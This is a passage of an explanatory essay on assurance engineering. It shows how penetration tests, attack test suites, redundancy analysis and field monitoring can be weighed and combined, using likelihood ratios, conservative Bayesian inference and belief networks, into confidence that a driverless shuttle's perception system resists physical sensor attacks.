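# Combining different kinds of evidence into confidence that a perception system resists attack

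## The claim, the four kinds of evidence and the decision they serve

A driverless vehicle steers and brakes according to what its sensors detect, so anyone who can deceive the sensors can endanger the people in and around it. Makers of such vehicles have to persuade others that deceiving the sensors is hard. They usually offer four kinds of evidence: reports from hired attackers, scores from test suites, analyses of the design, and records from vehicles on the road. Combining these into one judgment of how far to believe the maker is a problem in assurance, the branch of engineering concerned with justified trust in systems. Engineers have several methods for doing this. Bayesian belief networks update probabilities across a graph of linked statements. In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as assessors remove reasons for doubt. In Assurance 2.0, assessors establish a sound argument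 before they put a number on their confidence. All of these methods are less reliable if the same attacks are missing from every kind of evidence.

The vehicle's perception system uses sensor readings to work out what is nearby, how far away it is and which way it is moving. Cameras capture colour and shape but measure distance poorly. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses, which gives accurate distances but a fairly sparse outline of each object. Radar uses radio waves, works well in fog and measures speed directly, but it blurs shapes. Software, much of it trained on examples rather than written as rules, detects objects in these streams and merges them into a single list, a step called sensor fusion. The planning software works from that list, so the vehicle will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

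A physical attack on perception changes what reaches the sensors without tampering with the computers. The attacker puts an object in the scene, alters a surface, or aims light or some other signal at a sensor. As a result, the vehicle may miss a real obstacle, react to one that does not exist, or misjudge where an object is. The attacker needs no password, and the software runs as its makers intended, but on misleading input. Engineers already test for similar errors caused by dirt and low sun, but nobody arranges those conditions to cause errors. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach for the Assurance* traces cybersecurity threats to the ingenuity of human attackers, and an ingenious person will look for an arrangement that works, however rarely it would come about by chance.

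### A claim that somebody could refute

Engineers long treated safety and security as separate disciplines. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) describe safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment. A perception attack is a problem for both, since the attacker reaches the vehicle through its environment and the vehicle then harms somebody in it. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that a safety argument is incomplete and unconvincing unless it covers security.

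The maker has to defend a perception security claim, a statement that no attacker within specified limits of access, money and skill can make the perception system fail dangerously. The claim needs these limits because somebody with enough money and an hour alone with the sensors could fool any vehicle, which makes "Our vehicle cannot be fooled" false for every maker. Netkachova and Bloomfield use a claim worded almost like "Our vehicle is adequately secure" as their example of one too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. They break it down into smaller claims until evidence can bear on each.

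In an invented example, a driverless shuttle with a forward-facing camera, LiDAR and radar carries passengers along a fixed town route at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Its maker defends claim C: no object or signal that an outsider could place or aim within a stated budget makes the shuttle miss an obstacle at braking distance.

Nearly every phrase in C limits what it claims. An outsider is a person with no access to the shuttle's interior, its software or the maker's premises, so a bribed maintenance technician falls outside the claim. If the maker sets the outsider's budget at €10,000, an assessor should find C more believable than at €1 million, which would buy a second-hand shuttle to practise on. "At braking distance" means that the shuttle still has room to stop, so an obstacle that it registers too late counts as missed. That distance grows with speed and on wet roads, and the sensors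 perform differently at night, so the maker must also specify operating conditions such as the route, top speed and kinds of weather. If the maker leaves any of these open, two assessors who both say "90 percent" may be talking about different claims.

C does not cover phantom obstacles that make the shuttle brake hard for no reason, or the hacking of its software. The maker has to argue those separately.

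The threat model is the list of attackers, with their access and methods, against which the maker gathered the evidence. Netkachova and Bloomfield want analysts to state it openly, define attacks by capability and frequency, and justify the assumption that these adequately represent the attacks that are possible. Justifying that assumption is much harder than defining the attacks, because it concerns attacks that nobody has listed. Netkachova and Bloomfield also say that the weakening of controls as attackers and technology improve needs more scrutiny once security enters a safety argument. For example, what an attacker can buy for €10,000 will change over the working life of a shuttle that is never modified.

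C is the claim that *no* object or signal works as an attack, so one working attack is enough to refute it, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are.

### What the maker has in hand

The maker of the shuttle offers four evidence items, an evidence item being one body of results put forward for a claim.

The maker first hired specialists to run a penetration test, agreeing with them on the scope, the number of days and the degree of access. Such testers improvise and follow hunches. They report which attacks worked, how serious each was and how much effort it took. The maker then repairs the faults and the testers return for a retest. In the shuttle's retest, the earlier attacks no longer worked and the team found no new ones. This result measures how the shuttle stood up to that team, with its tools, in the days agreed. Another team, or the same team with another month, might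 have found attacks that worked.

The attack test suite relies on a catalogue of known attacks rather than hunches. Engineers run these attacks repeatedly, on a track or in simulation, varying the distance, angle and light, and count how often the shuttle fails to detect the obstacle. Here they ran 4,602 trials without a failure. This result is in a sense the most objective evidence in the file, but it measures the failure rate only for the attacks in the catalogue, in the proportions that the suite's designers chose. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs an attack to get past it, has no reason to keep to those attacks or proportions.

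Simulation adds a further step to the argument. Netkachova and Bloomfield explain that the analyst replaces the claim about the real system with a claim about a model under simulated attacks, and must then show that the model is good enough for the purpose. To illustrate the risk of relying on a poor model, they cite a 2013 conference talk in which Hugo Teso claimed that an Android phone could hijack an aircraft, and demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. They think a detailed analysis would show that the simulated set-up was unrealistic and that the attack would fail on certified flight systems. If so, the simulator exaggerated the threat, but a simulator could just as easily hide a threat by rendering laser reflections too cleanly.

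The third item comes from analysing the design, without carrying out any attacks. Analysts suppose that one sensor has stopped working or gives wrong readings, and trace whether the others would still put the obstacle on the list. They report a table of failures and fallbacks. For the shuttle, they found that if any one of the three sensors fails, the other two still suffice. This finding holds as long as only one sensor fails at a time. It does not cover attacks that defeat several sensors at once, and Netkachova and Bloomfield warn in general terms that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers.

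Last, the operator has monitored the shuttles in service for a year. The vehicles log moments when the sensors disagree or the brakes come on late, and analysts investigate the suspicious ones. They have confirmed no attacks. This is limited evidence that the shuttles resist attack, because it covers only attacks that somebody attempted and the operator recognised. If nobody tried, the result shows how attractive the shuttle is as a target but almost nothing about how well it resists. An attack may also never trigger a log entry if it leaves all three sensors agreeing that the road is empty.

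So the maker has a list of repaired faults, a rate, a property of a design and a count of events. These have no common unit, and averaging them would make no sense.

### From results to confidence

Inferring C from a clean retest takes further reasons, because the retest covers a few weeks of work by a particular team and C covers anything that any outsider might do. Those reasons might include that the testers were at least as able as the attackers in the threat model, and that the software on the road is the software they tested. Netkachova and Bloomfield set out a common framework for this, called Claims, Argument, Evidence. Claims are assertions put forward for acceptance, evidence is the basis for justifying them, and arguments link the two. A claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. An argument leg is an item of evidence together with the assumptions and reasoning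 that connect it to the claim. The shuttle's case for C has four legs.

The whole structure is an assurance case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The argument is needed to explain how the evidence supports the claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that collecting the work products that standards require is no longer enough to justify releasing an automated vehicle, and that the maker must also argue how the evidence contributes to safety. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks high-level goals into smaller ones and links these to evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) credits the notation with helping people spot gaps but finds that it offers limited guidance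 on whether the evidence is good enough. A reader can therefore see from the diagram what supports C without knowing how strongly to believe it.

Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim, C, being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. This probability is subjective, and it is hard to see what else it could be, since C is either true or false of this shuttle and there is no long run of identical shuttles in which to count how often it holds. The number can be understood by comparison with a lottery. An assessor can be offered a prize either if C is true or if a ball drawn blind from an urn of a hundred is white. If she has no preference between the two offers when ninety balls are white, her confidence in C is 0.9. A colleague with the same file may arrive at 0.7, but the rules of probability constrain how each assessor's beliefs fit together and how they should change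 when new results come in.

Confidence of 0.9 in C means that the assessor sees a one in ten chance that some workable attack within the budget exists, not that one attack in ten succeeds. If such an attack exists, whoever finds it may be able to use it every day. The 4,602 trials are direct evidence about a success rate but only indirect evidence about whether such an attack exists. The weight of an item of evidence is how far it should change the assessor's confidence, and the assessor has to work out each item's weight before combining the evidence.

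### Who decides, and under what rules

Someone has to decide whether to allow the shuttle on the road. In much of the world, that is an approval authority. In the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, it is a release board inside the company. Either body can attach conditions, such as a lower top speed or a route without schools, but it must still grant or refuse permission under those conditions. Whoever decides therefore combines the four kinds of evidence somehow. If one person does this in their head, nobody else can check which kind of evidence was decisive or what would have changed the decision.

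New international rules have made the question more pressing. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, both on automated driving systems. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the two contain identical sets of rules, and WP.29 voted twice because countries belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, so one authority's approval takes effect in many countries. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the parties to this agreement are expected to begin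 incorporating some or all of the text into their national rules, and that a country that cannot do so gives notice of the reason.

In a notice of 30 July, after the June vote, the United Nations (2026) still calls No. 185 a draft and gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure rules that out.

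Both texts rest on a safety case. Describing the drafts as they stood in May, the law blog Inside Global Tech (2026) says the case documents claims, arguments and supporting evidence for review by an authority or a designated assessor. Makers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must monitor their vehicles in service. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management system and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company advising the UK Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles like the shuttle, had already recommended that makers submit a safety case report, because the technology was moving quickly and no standardised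 method of safety assurance existed.

The new rules include cybersecurity, but the available accounts of it are brief. Inside Global Tech notes that automated driving systems must incorporate cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 155, deals specifically with vehicle cybersecurity. According to the security firm NCC Group (2025), it requires the maker to have a cybersecurity management system and to show evidence of cyber risk management for each new vehicle type. It is less clear whether a misleading object at the roadside counts as a cybersecurity threat. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, but a roadside object need not compromise any control unit. The maker would still have to answer for it, since the drafts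 require the system to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects. The drafts also require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is awkward to apply to attacks, because an object that hides a pedestrian from the software might not affect a human driver at all.

There is no sign that the rules prescribe how an authority should combine the evidence. The best indication comes from comments on the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States. The Alliance objected to much of the draft as too prescriptive, including the way it specifies the claims-arguments-evidence structure. But it also complained that the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and no guidance on how to quantify which situations are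 "reasonably foreseeable". The Alliance would probably have objected to a compulsory formula for confidence, and its comments on the safety case mention none. This is an inference from what the comments leave out, and WP.29 later amended the draft.

The Alliance also asserts that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. It has an interest in saying so, since it opposes review before deployment in the United States, but the worry is reasonable. Foreseeability is especially hard to judge when an attacker has yet to invent the situation.

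WP.29 may adopt an interpretation document with further guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). One GlobalAutoRegs entry records a proposed passage that would let makers use different approaches or combine several, with none presumed better. The passage concerns only the comparison with a human driver. An authority reviewing the shuttle's file today would find four favourable results and have to decide for itself how much confidence they justify together.

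## From a test result to a weight of evidence

Before the authority combines the shuttle's four results, it has to decide how much weight to give each one on its own. Some clean results are hard to get, but almost any vehicle would get others, so an assessor needs to know which kind she has before she lets it change her confidence in C.

### The observation and its meaning

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, get from a result to a claim in two steps. They first establish a measured claim, which states what somebody observed, and then infer a useful claim, which states what the observation means for the property at stake. One of their measured claims is "no failures in n tests", and a useful claim that might follow from it is "achieved reliability 0.99". That inference requires a theory of testing, which has conditions of its own.

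The measured claim from the shuttle's test suite is that the shuttle registered the obstacle in time in all 4,602 trials. The useful claim is that attacks of the catalogued kinds rarely or never make it miss an obstacle, which is still much narrower than C. The measured claim from the retest is that a particular team found no working attack in the agreed number of days. A useful claim would be that an outsider with €10,000 is also unlikely to find one.

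People often move from the first kind of claim to the second without noticing. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Examiners counted the bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. This seemed to support armouring the fuselage. But the examiners had seen only planes that survived, so the correct measured claim was that the fuselage can take the heaviest damage. Planes with badly damaged engines had not returned, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The same mistake is easy to make with the shuttle's service records. The operator observed only that no attack showed up in the logs, which does not establish that no attacks took place.

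Each step may also need a sideclaim, a statement of the conditions under which it is valid. For a test these include that the engineers tested the real system and could tell a pass from a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the two sources of uncertainty:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim

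The vertical bar means "given". If the assessor assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the inference and 0.9 to the sideclaim that the tested software is the same software used on the road, her confidence in the useful claim is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### How far a result should move the assessor

Let E stand for a result, such as a clean retest, and not-C for the statement that C is false, meaning that some workable attack exists within the budget. The odds on C are the probability of C divided by the probability of not-C, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and 0.8 to odds of 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

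odds on C after E = odds on C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the shuttle is secure by its probability if the shuttle is vulnerable. Its logarithm, log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)], is I. J. Good's measure of the weight of evidence, which he and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. A positive value favours C, a negative value counts against it, and a value of zero should leave the assessor's confidence unchanged.

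The numbers used here for the shuttle example are invented. Before she sees any evidence, the assessor gives C a probability of 0.5. For each of the four items, P(clean | C) = 0.95 and P(clean | not-C) = 0.20. The likelihood ratio of a clean item is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and Good's measure, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 0.68. A single clean item raises her odds from 1 to 4.75, and so her confidence from 50 percent to 4.75 / 5.75, or 82.6 percent. Her confidence after several clean items should depend on how the items are related, and Bayesian belief networks can be used to calculate it.

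P(clean | C) is a little below 1 because a secure shuttle can still get an unfavourable report, for instance when testers announce an attack that turns out to exceed the budget. An unfavourable report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80, or one sixteenth, and would lower her confidence in C from 50 percent to about 6 percent. If the maker then confirmed that the attack worked within the budget, that would show C to be false.

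The second probability, the chance that a vulnerable shuttle would produce the same clean result, affects the final confidence far more than the first. Raising P(clean | C) from 0.95 to 0.99 raises that confidence only from 82.6 to 83.2 percent. The next table varies the second probability while keeping P(clean | C) at 0.95 and the starting confidence at 50 percent.

| P(clean), if the shuttle is vulnerable | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Confidence in C after a clean result |
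|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 51.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 65.5% |
| 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.68 | 82.6% |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 1.28 | 95.0% |
| 0.01 | 95.0 | 1.98 | 99.0% |

Passing a test that a vulnerable shuttle would pass nine times in ten adds barely more than one percentage point of confidence that the shuttle resists attack, regardless of the test's length or cost.

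High final confidence can hide weak evidence. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example of software testing, with probabilities they describe as plucked from the air. A correct system passes the tests 98.53 percent of the time and an incorrect one 33.07 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of just under 3. An assessor who sees a pass ends up 99.49 percent confident that the system is correct, but she was already about 98.5 percent confident before the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby call the evidential weight "rather poor" and trace part of the problem to the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test passed. When they require good evidence beforehand that the specification is testable, which makes a sound oracle more likely, the incorrect system's pass rate drops to 13.33 percent and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5 with no additional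 tests.

Assessors rarely have statistics for P(E | not-C), so they have to judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. Their 2024 paper gives a verbal scale on which "surprised" means a probability of 0.1 and "neutral" means 0.5. For each item of evidence, the assessor can ask how surprised she would be to see it if she knew that somebody could fool this shuttle. The invented 0.20 means being fairly surprised.

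### What a vulnerable shuttle would have shown

For the penetration test, P(clean | not-C) is the chance that the team misses an existing weakness. Suppose the team has a one in three chance of finding it each week. The chance of missing it for four weeks is then (2/3)^4, or about 0.20. Another four weeks would reduce that to 0.04 if the weekly chance stayed the same, but it would probably fall because testers try their best ideas first. A team without a radar specialist might never find a radar weakness, however long the contract.

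Access matters as much as time. An attacker might buy a LiDAR of the same model and practise on it for months. Failure is less surprising from testers who had only a few days on a track with the finished vehicle. How they spent the retest also matters. If they mostly checked that the maker's repairs had held, a shuttle with an unrelated weakness would almost certainly have passed.

The weight of the redundancy analysis depends on which common failures the analysts considered, meaning single causes that disable several sensors together. A shuttle that copes with the loss of any one sensor can still miss an obstacle that neither camera nor LiDAR detects, or one that the sensors detect but the fusion software discards. If most real weaknesses are of this sort, nearly every vulnerable shuttle would get the same favourable table, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Littlewood and Wright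 (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that theory and experiment have both shown independence between diverse systems to be "extremely elusive". An analysis that assumes independence therefore carries little weight, because it leaves out common failures.

A vulnerable shuttle's service records stay clean unless somebody carries out a working attack and the operator recognises it. Let a be the chance that somebody carried out such an attack during the year and r the chance that the operator would have recognised it. Leaving false alarms aside,

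P(clean | not-C) = 1 − a × r

If a is 0.10 and r is 0.50, the result is 0.95, the same as for a secure shuttle, so the year of monitoring has no weight. For the result to be as low as the invented 0.20, a and r would both have to be close to 0.9. That is hard to believe for a slow shuttle in a quiet town, so the example gives monitoring too much weight. It uses the same figure for all four items only to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

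The operator can at least improve r. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe what this takes for a safety monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. When the monitor wrongly allows a movement, analysts discover the error only by comparing the decision with what happened next. When it intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Many logs are too coarse for this because they record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also assume that analysts label each event correctly, which an attack on perception could easily prevent. If the attacker makes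 the road look empty to the vehicle, analysts who judge the event from the vehicle's own list of objects will see an empty road too.

### What 4,602 clean trials show

The test suite is the only item with a standard calculation. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe. The utility wanted to show that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

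Let p be the unknown failure rate. With no other information, the assessor can start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Updating the uniform prior on that result gives

P(p < b | n trials, no failures) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

where b is the bound she wants to claim. With b at 0.001, she needs 0.999^(n+1) to be no more than 0.01 if she is to be 99 percent confident. The smallest n that achieves this is 4,602. (The classical calculation, which does without a prior, requires 4,603.)

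The bound depends on future inputs being drawn in the same way as the tests. The utility had a simulator, and all parties accepted that the demands it produced were statistically representative of those the reactor would generate. For the shuttle, attacks would have to be random draws from the suite's catalogue, but an adaptive attacker does not choose attacks at random.

The trials' independence is also doubtful. If engineers run the same few objects down the same track at slightly different angles, 4,602 trials may provide much less information than 4,602 independent trials would. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect on what an assessor could claim.

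The possibility of faulty scoring also limits the weight of a clean test result. In their 2007 paper, Littlewood and Wright set the probability of a clean test at (1 − p)^n if the oracle is correct, and at 1 if it is incorrect. The second value is deliberately pessimistic, but it is plausible for the shuttle. For example, the scoring software might count an obstacle as detected whenever it appears on the list, even if the shuttle is by then too close to stop. A dangerously vulnerable shuttle could then get a clean result. If the assessor sees a 10 percent chance of a fault like this and makes the same pessimistic assumption, P(clean | not-C) is at least 0.10 and the likelihood ratio is at most 10, however many trials the engineers run.

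Even with perfect sampling and scoring, the bound applies to a failure rate, whereas C is the claim that no workable attack exists. A shuttle that fails one trial in a thousand has a 1 percent chance of passing all 4,602 trials. One that fails one in ten thousand has a 63 percent chance, and one whose only weakness is missing from the catalogue will always pass. So P(clean | not-C) for the suite depends mostly on how its designers chose what to include, and the large number of trials is little evidence of how well they chose.

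Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what to do when a test fails and engineers repair the fault. Regulators had considered repeating the same test on the repaired system, as if it were new. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failure, and that even an unrepaired system would eventually pass if tested often enough. By their calculation, a failure on the 1,000th trial should raise the requirement to 5,635 further failure-free trials, whereas a failure on the last trial should reduce it to 2,033. The shuttle's maker is in a similar position with its penetration test, since the retest was clean but the first test was not.

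They also warn against treating 99 percent confidence in the bound as knowledge that the failure rate is one in a thousand. The remaining 1 percent covers every rate from one in a thousand up to certain failure. The bound also gives surprisingly little assurance about future performance. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50 percent. Similarly, with a uniform prior, a shuttle that has passed 4,602 trials has about an even chance of passing all of the next 4,602.

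### Adding prior confidence

Assessors usually also know something about how the developers worked, what the analysts checked and how similar products turned out. A uniform prior cannot use this information, and it gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. An assessor who starts from it can therefore never come to believe that no attack works, however many trials she sees.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by combining prior confidence that a system is free of faults with a record of operation without failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the formula. Let P0 be the prior probability that the system has no relevant faults, n the number of past trials, all without failure, and m the number of future trials. If the system does have faults, let q be its failure rate. The probability that it passes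 the next m trials is

R = [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^n]

The numerator is the prior probability of passing all n + m trials, and the denominator is the prior probability of passing the first n. The assessor can seldom justify a value for q, so she uses whichever value makes R smallest. That value must lie between 0 and 1, because if q were 1, the first clean trial would have ruled out faults, and if q were 0, the faults would never cause a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo also prove that spreading the doubt over many values of q cannot make R lower than concentrating it on the worst one.

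With P0 = 0.5, 4,602 past trials and 4,602 future ones, the worst q is about one in 5,200 and R is 82.8 percent, compared with 50 percent from the uniform prior. The closeness to the 82.6 percent above is a coincidence. With P0 = 0.9, R is 97.4 percent. The benefit shrinks as the assessor looks further ahead. If she starts at 0.5 and looks ahead ten times as many trials as she has seen, R is about 60 percent, and it falls towards 50 percent as the number of future trials grows. A single failure removes the benefit, since the system then certainly has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly flawless product when it fails.

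Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one question may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor asks about C itself instead of the next 4,602 trials. The worst case is now a weakness so rare that the suite would practically never hit it, so her confidence in C stays at 0.5 after any number of clean trials.

Choosing a prior because it looks pessimistic is also risky. An assessor might assume that a faulty shuttle is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1, so that it fails half its trials on average. But a shuttle that bad would almost never pass 4,602 trials. If she started with a 0.5 probability that this shuttle is fault-free, she would end with 99.98 percent, and nearly all of that confidence would come from her assumption about failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such a prior "deceptive".

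Giving a perception system a substantial chance of being free of faults is also open to question. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for autonomous vehicle software because that software relies on imperfect machine learning. The objection is strong, and the maker's best reply is that C concerns only faults that an outsider could exploit within the budget and at braking distance. C could therefore be true even if the software often misidentified shop signs.

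Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid the problem by starting from a weaker belief. Their assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and wants to claim a looser bound b. After n miles without failure, the worst case comes down to prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

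odds that the rate is below b = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]^n

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives figures for fatal accidents in ordinary traffic, with no attackers involved. The aim is to be 95 percent confident that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. The engineering target, ε, is a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor with a prior confidence of 0.9 that the vehicles meet the target needs 69 million miles without a fatality, and one with a prior confidence of 0.1 needs 476 million. The classical method, which ignores prior knowledge, requires 275 million. To reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19, the first assessor needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2, while the second needs 171. Neither can ever claim a rate below ε, however far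 the vehicles drive, because their prior beliefs gave no grounds for one.

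## Bayesian belief networks

After weighing the shuttle's four results one by one, an assessor still has to combine them. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent of one another, given whether the perception system resists attack. To build a Bayesian belief network (BBN), she has to draw how the results are related before she calculates anything.

Engineers have used BBNs to assess critical systems since the 1990s. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*, describe a project begun in 1993 to combine test data, expert judgement and facts about the development process into a single assessment. They compared several theories of uncertainty and chose Bayesian probability. Dempster-Shafer theory, one of the alternatives, could not account for dependence between bodies of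 evidence, and they thought this omission could make safety assessments seriously overoptimistic.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in a BBN stands for something uncertain and has a set of possible values, such as true and false for C. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first, which is called its parent. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has only a prior probability for each value. The arrows may not form a loop.

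In an illustration by Fenton and colleagues, a node for software reliability has two parents, the number of hidden faults and the amount of use. The probability of high reliability is 0.7 with few faults and light use, and 0.1 with many faults and heavy use. Each parent can be low, medium or high, so the node's probability table needs nine columns.

The arrows the assessor leaves out matter as much as the ones she draws, because they show what she takes to be unrelated. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once she knows Z, learning Y doesn't change the probability she assigns to X, so that P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). For example, if fog degrades both the camera and the LiDAR, an assessor who hears that the camera has failed should suspect fog and expect trouble from the LiDAR too. But if she already knows there is fog, she may learn nothing more about the LiDAR from the camera's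 failure.

These assumptions reduce the number of probabilities she has to supply. As Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) explain in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, a BBN represents the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each node:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

Specifying the joint distribution of five true-or-false statements takes 31 separate probabilities if nothing is assumed about how they depend on each other. If one statement is the only parent of the other four in the network, nine are enough.

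Fenton and colleagues describe two difficult steps in building a network. The assessor first chooses the nodes and arrows, then fills in the tables from data or expert judgement. When she enters an observed value, software recalculates the probabilities of all the other nodes, both along and against the arrows. In the reliability example, evidence of experienced staff changes the forecast of reliability, and evidence of poor reliability changes the probability that the staff were experienced. In a case study with assessors at Lloyd's Register, drawing a network with a specialist led to improvements in the safety case.

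### The shuttle's four results

The simplest network for the shuttle has an arrow from C to each of the four results and no arrows between the results. The prior probability of C is 0.5. Each result has the same table as before, with a 0.95 probability of being clean if C is true and 0.20 if C is false.

The probability that C is true and all four results are clean is 0.5 × 0.95^4, or 0.4073. The probability that C is false and all four are clean is 0.5 × 0.20^4, or 0.0008. The assessor's confidence in C is therefore 0.4073 / (0.4073 + 0.0008), or 99.8 percent. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same answer, since 4.75^4 is about 509 and odds of 509 to 1 correspond to 99.8 percent.

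| Clean results | Combined likelihood ratio | Confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 82.6% |
| 2 | 22.6 | 95.8% |
| 3 | 107 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 509 | 99.8% |

None of the four items is especially strong. The figure is high because the assessor left out the arrows between the results, which assumes that they are conditionally independent given C. This assumption matters most when C is false. It means that if the shuttle has a weakness and the penetration testers missed it, the test suite is no more likely to have missed it too. Only one vulnerable shuttle in 625 would then get four clean results.

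That is hard to believe, because "C is false" covers everything from a crude trick to an attack nobody has thought of, and a weakness that the testers struggle to find is probably also hard for the suite's designers to anticipate. Adding a node for a shared cause of the results would lower the 99.8 percent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call two arguments independent if the assessor can multiply the doubts each one leaves, so that two arguments which each give 90 percent confidence together give 99 percent. They think such independence is unlikely in practice. Even the scientific community's mix of people and methods has its limits, and they cite research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light. But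 they point out that dependence can help. If an engineer knows where the first argument is weak and designs the second to be strong there, the pair may give more confidence than independent arguments would.

They also show why a second argument may be worth having at all. Let α be the doubt that remains in a claim after testing if the assumptions behind the tests are true. If the assessor pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever those assumptions are false, then

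doubt ≤ α × P(assumptions true) + P(assumptions false)

With α at 0.01 and 99 percent confidence in the assumptions, the limit on doubt is about 0.02, twice what it would be if the assumptions were certain. More tests reduce α but not the doubt about the assumptions, so the limit can't fall below 0.01. A different kind of evidence might lower the limit if its own assumptions don't fail in the same circumstances.

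### Two legs and one specification

Littlewood and Wright examined this problem in a network small enough to solve with algebra. In their example, two argument legs support the claim that a safety program fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. One is a series of tests without failures, and the other is formal verification, a mathematical check that the program meets its specification.

The network has six nodes: the true failure rate, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, the test result, the verification result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. The specification is a parent of the failure rate, the oracle and the verification result, because engineers work from it when they write the software, decide what counts as a pass and carry out the verification. The failure rate is also a parent of both results, and the oracle is a parent of the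 test result. Leaving out the final decision, which follows from the two results, the product is

P(specification) × P(oracle | specification) × P(rate | specification) × P(tests | rate, oracle) × P(verification | rate, specification)

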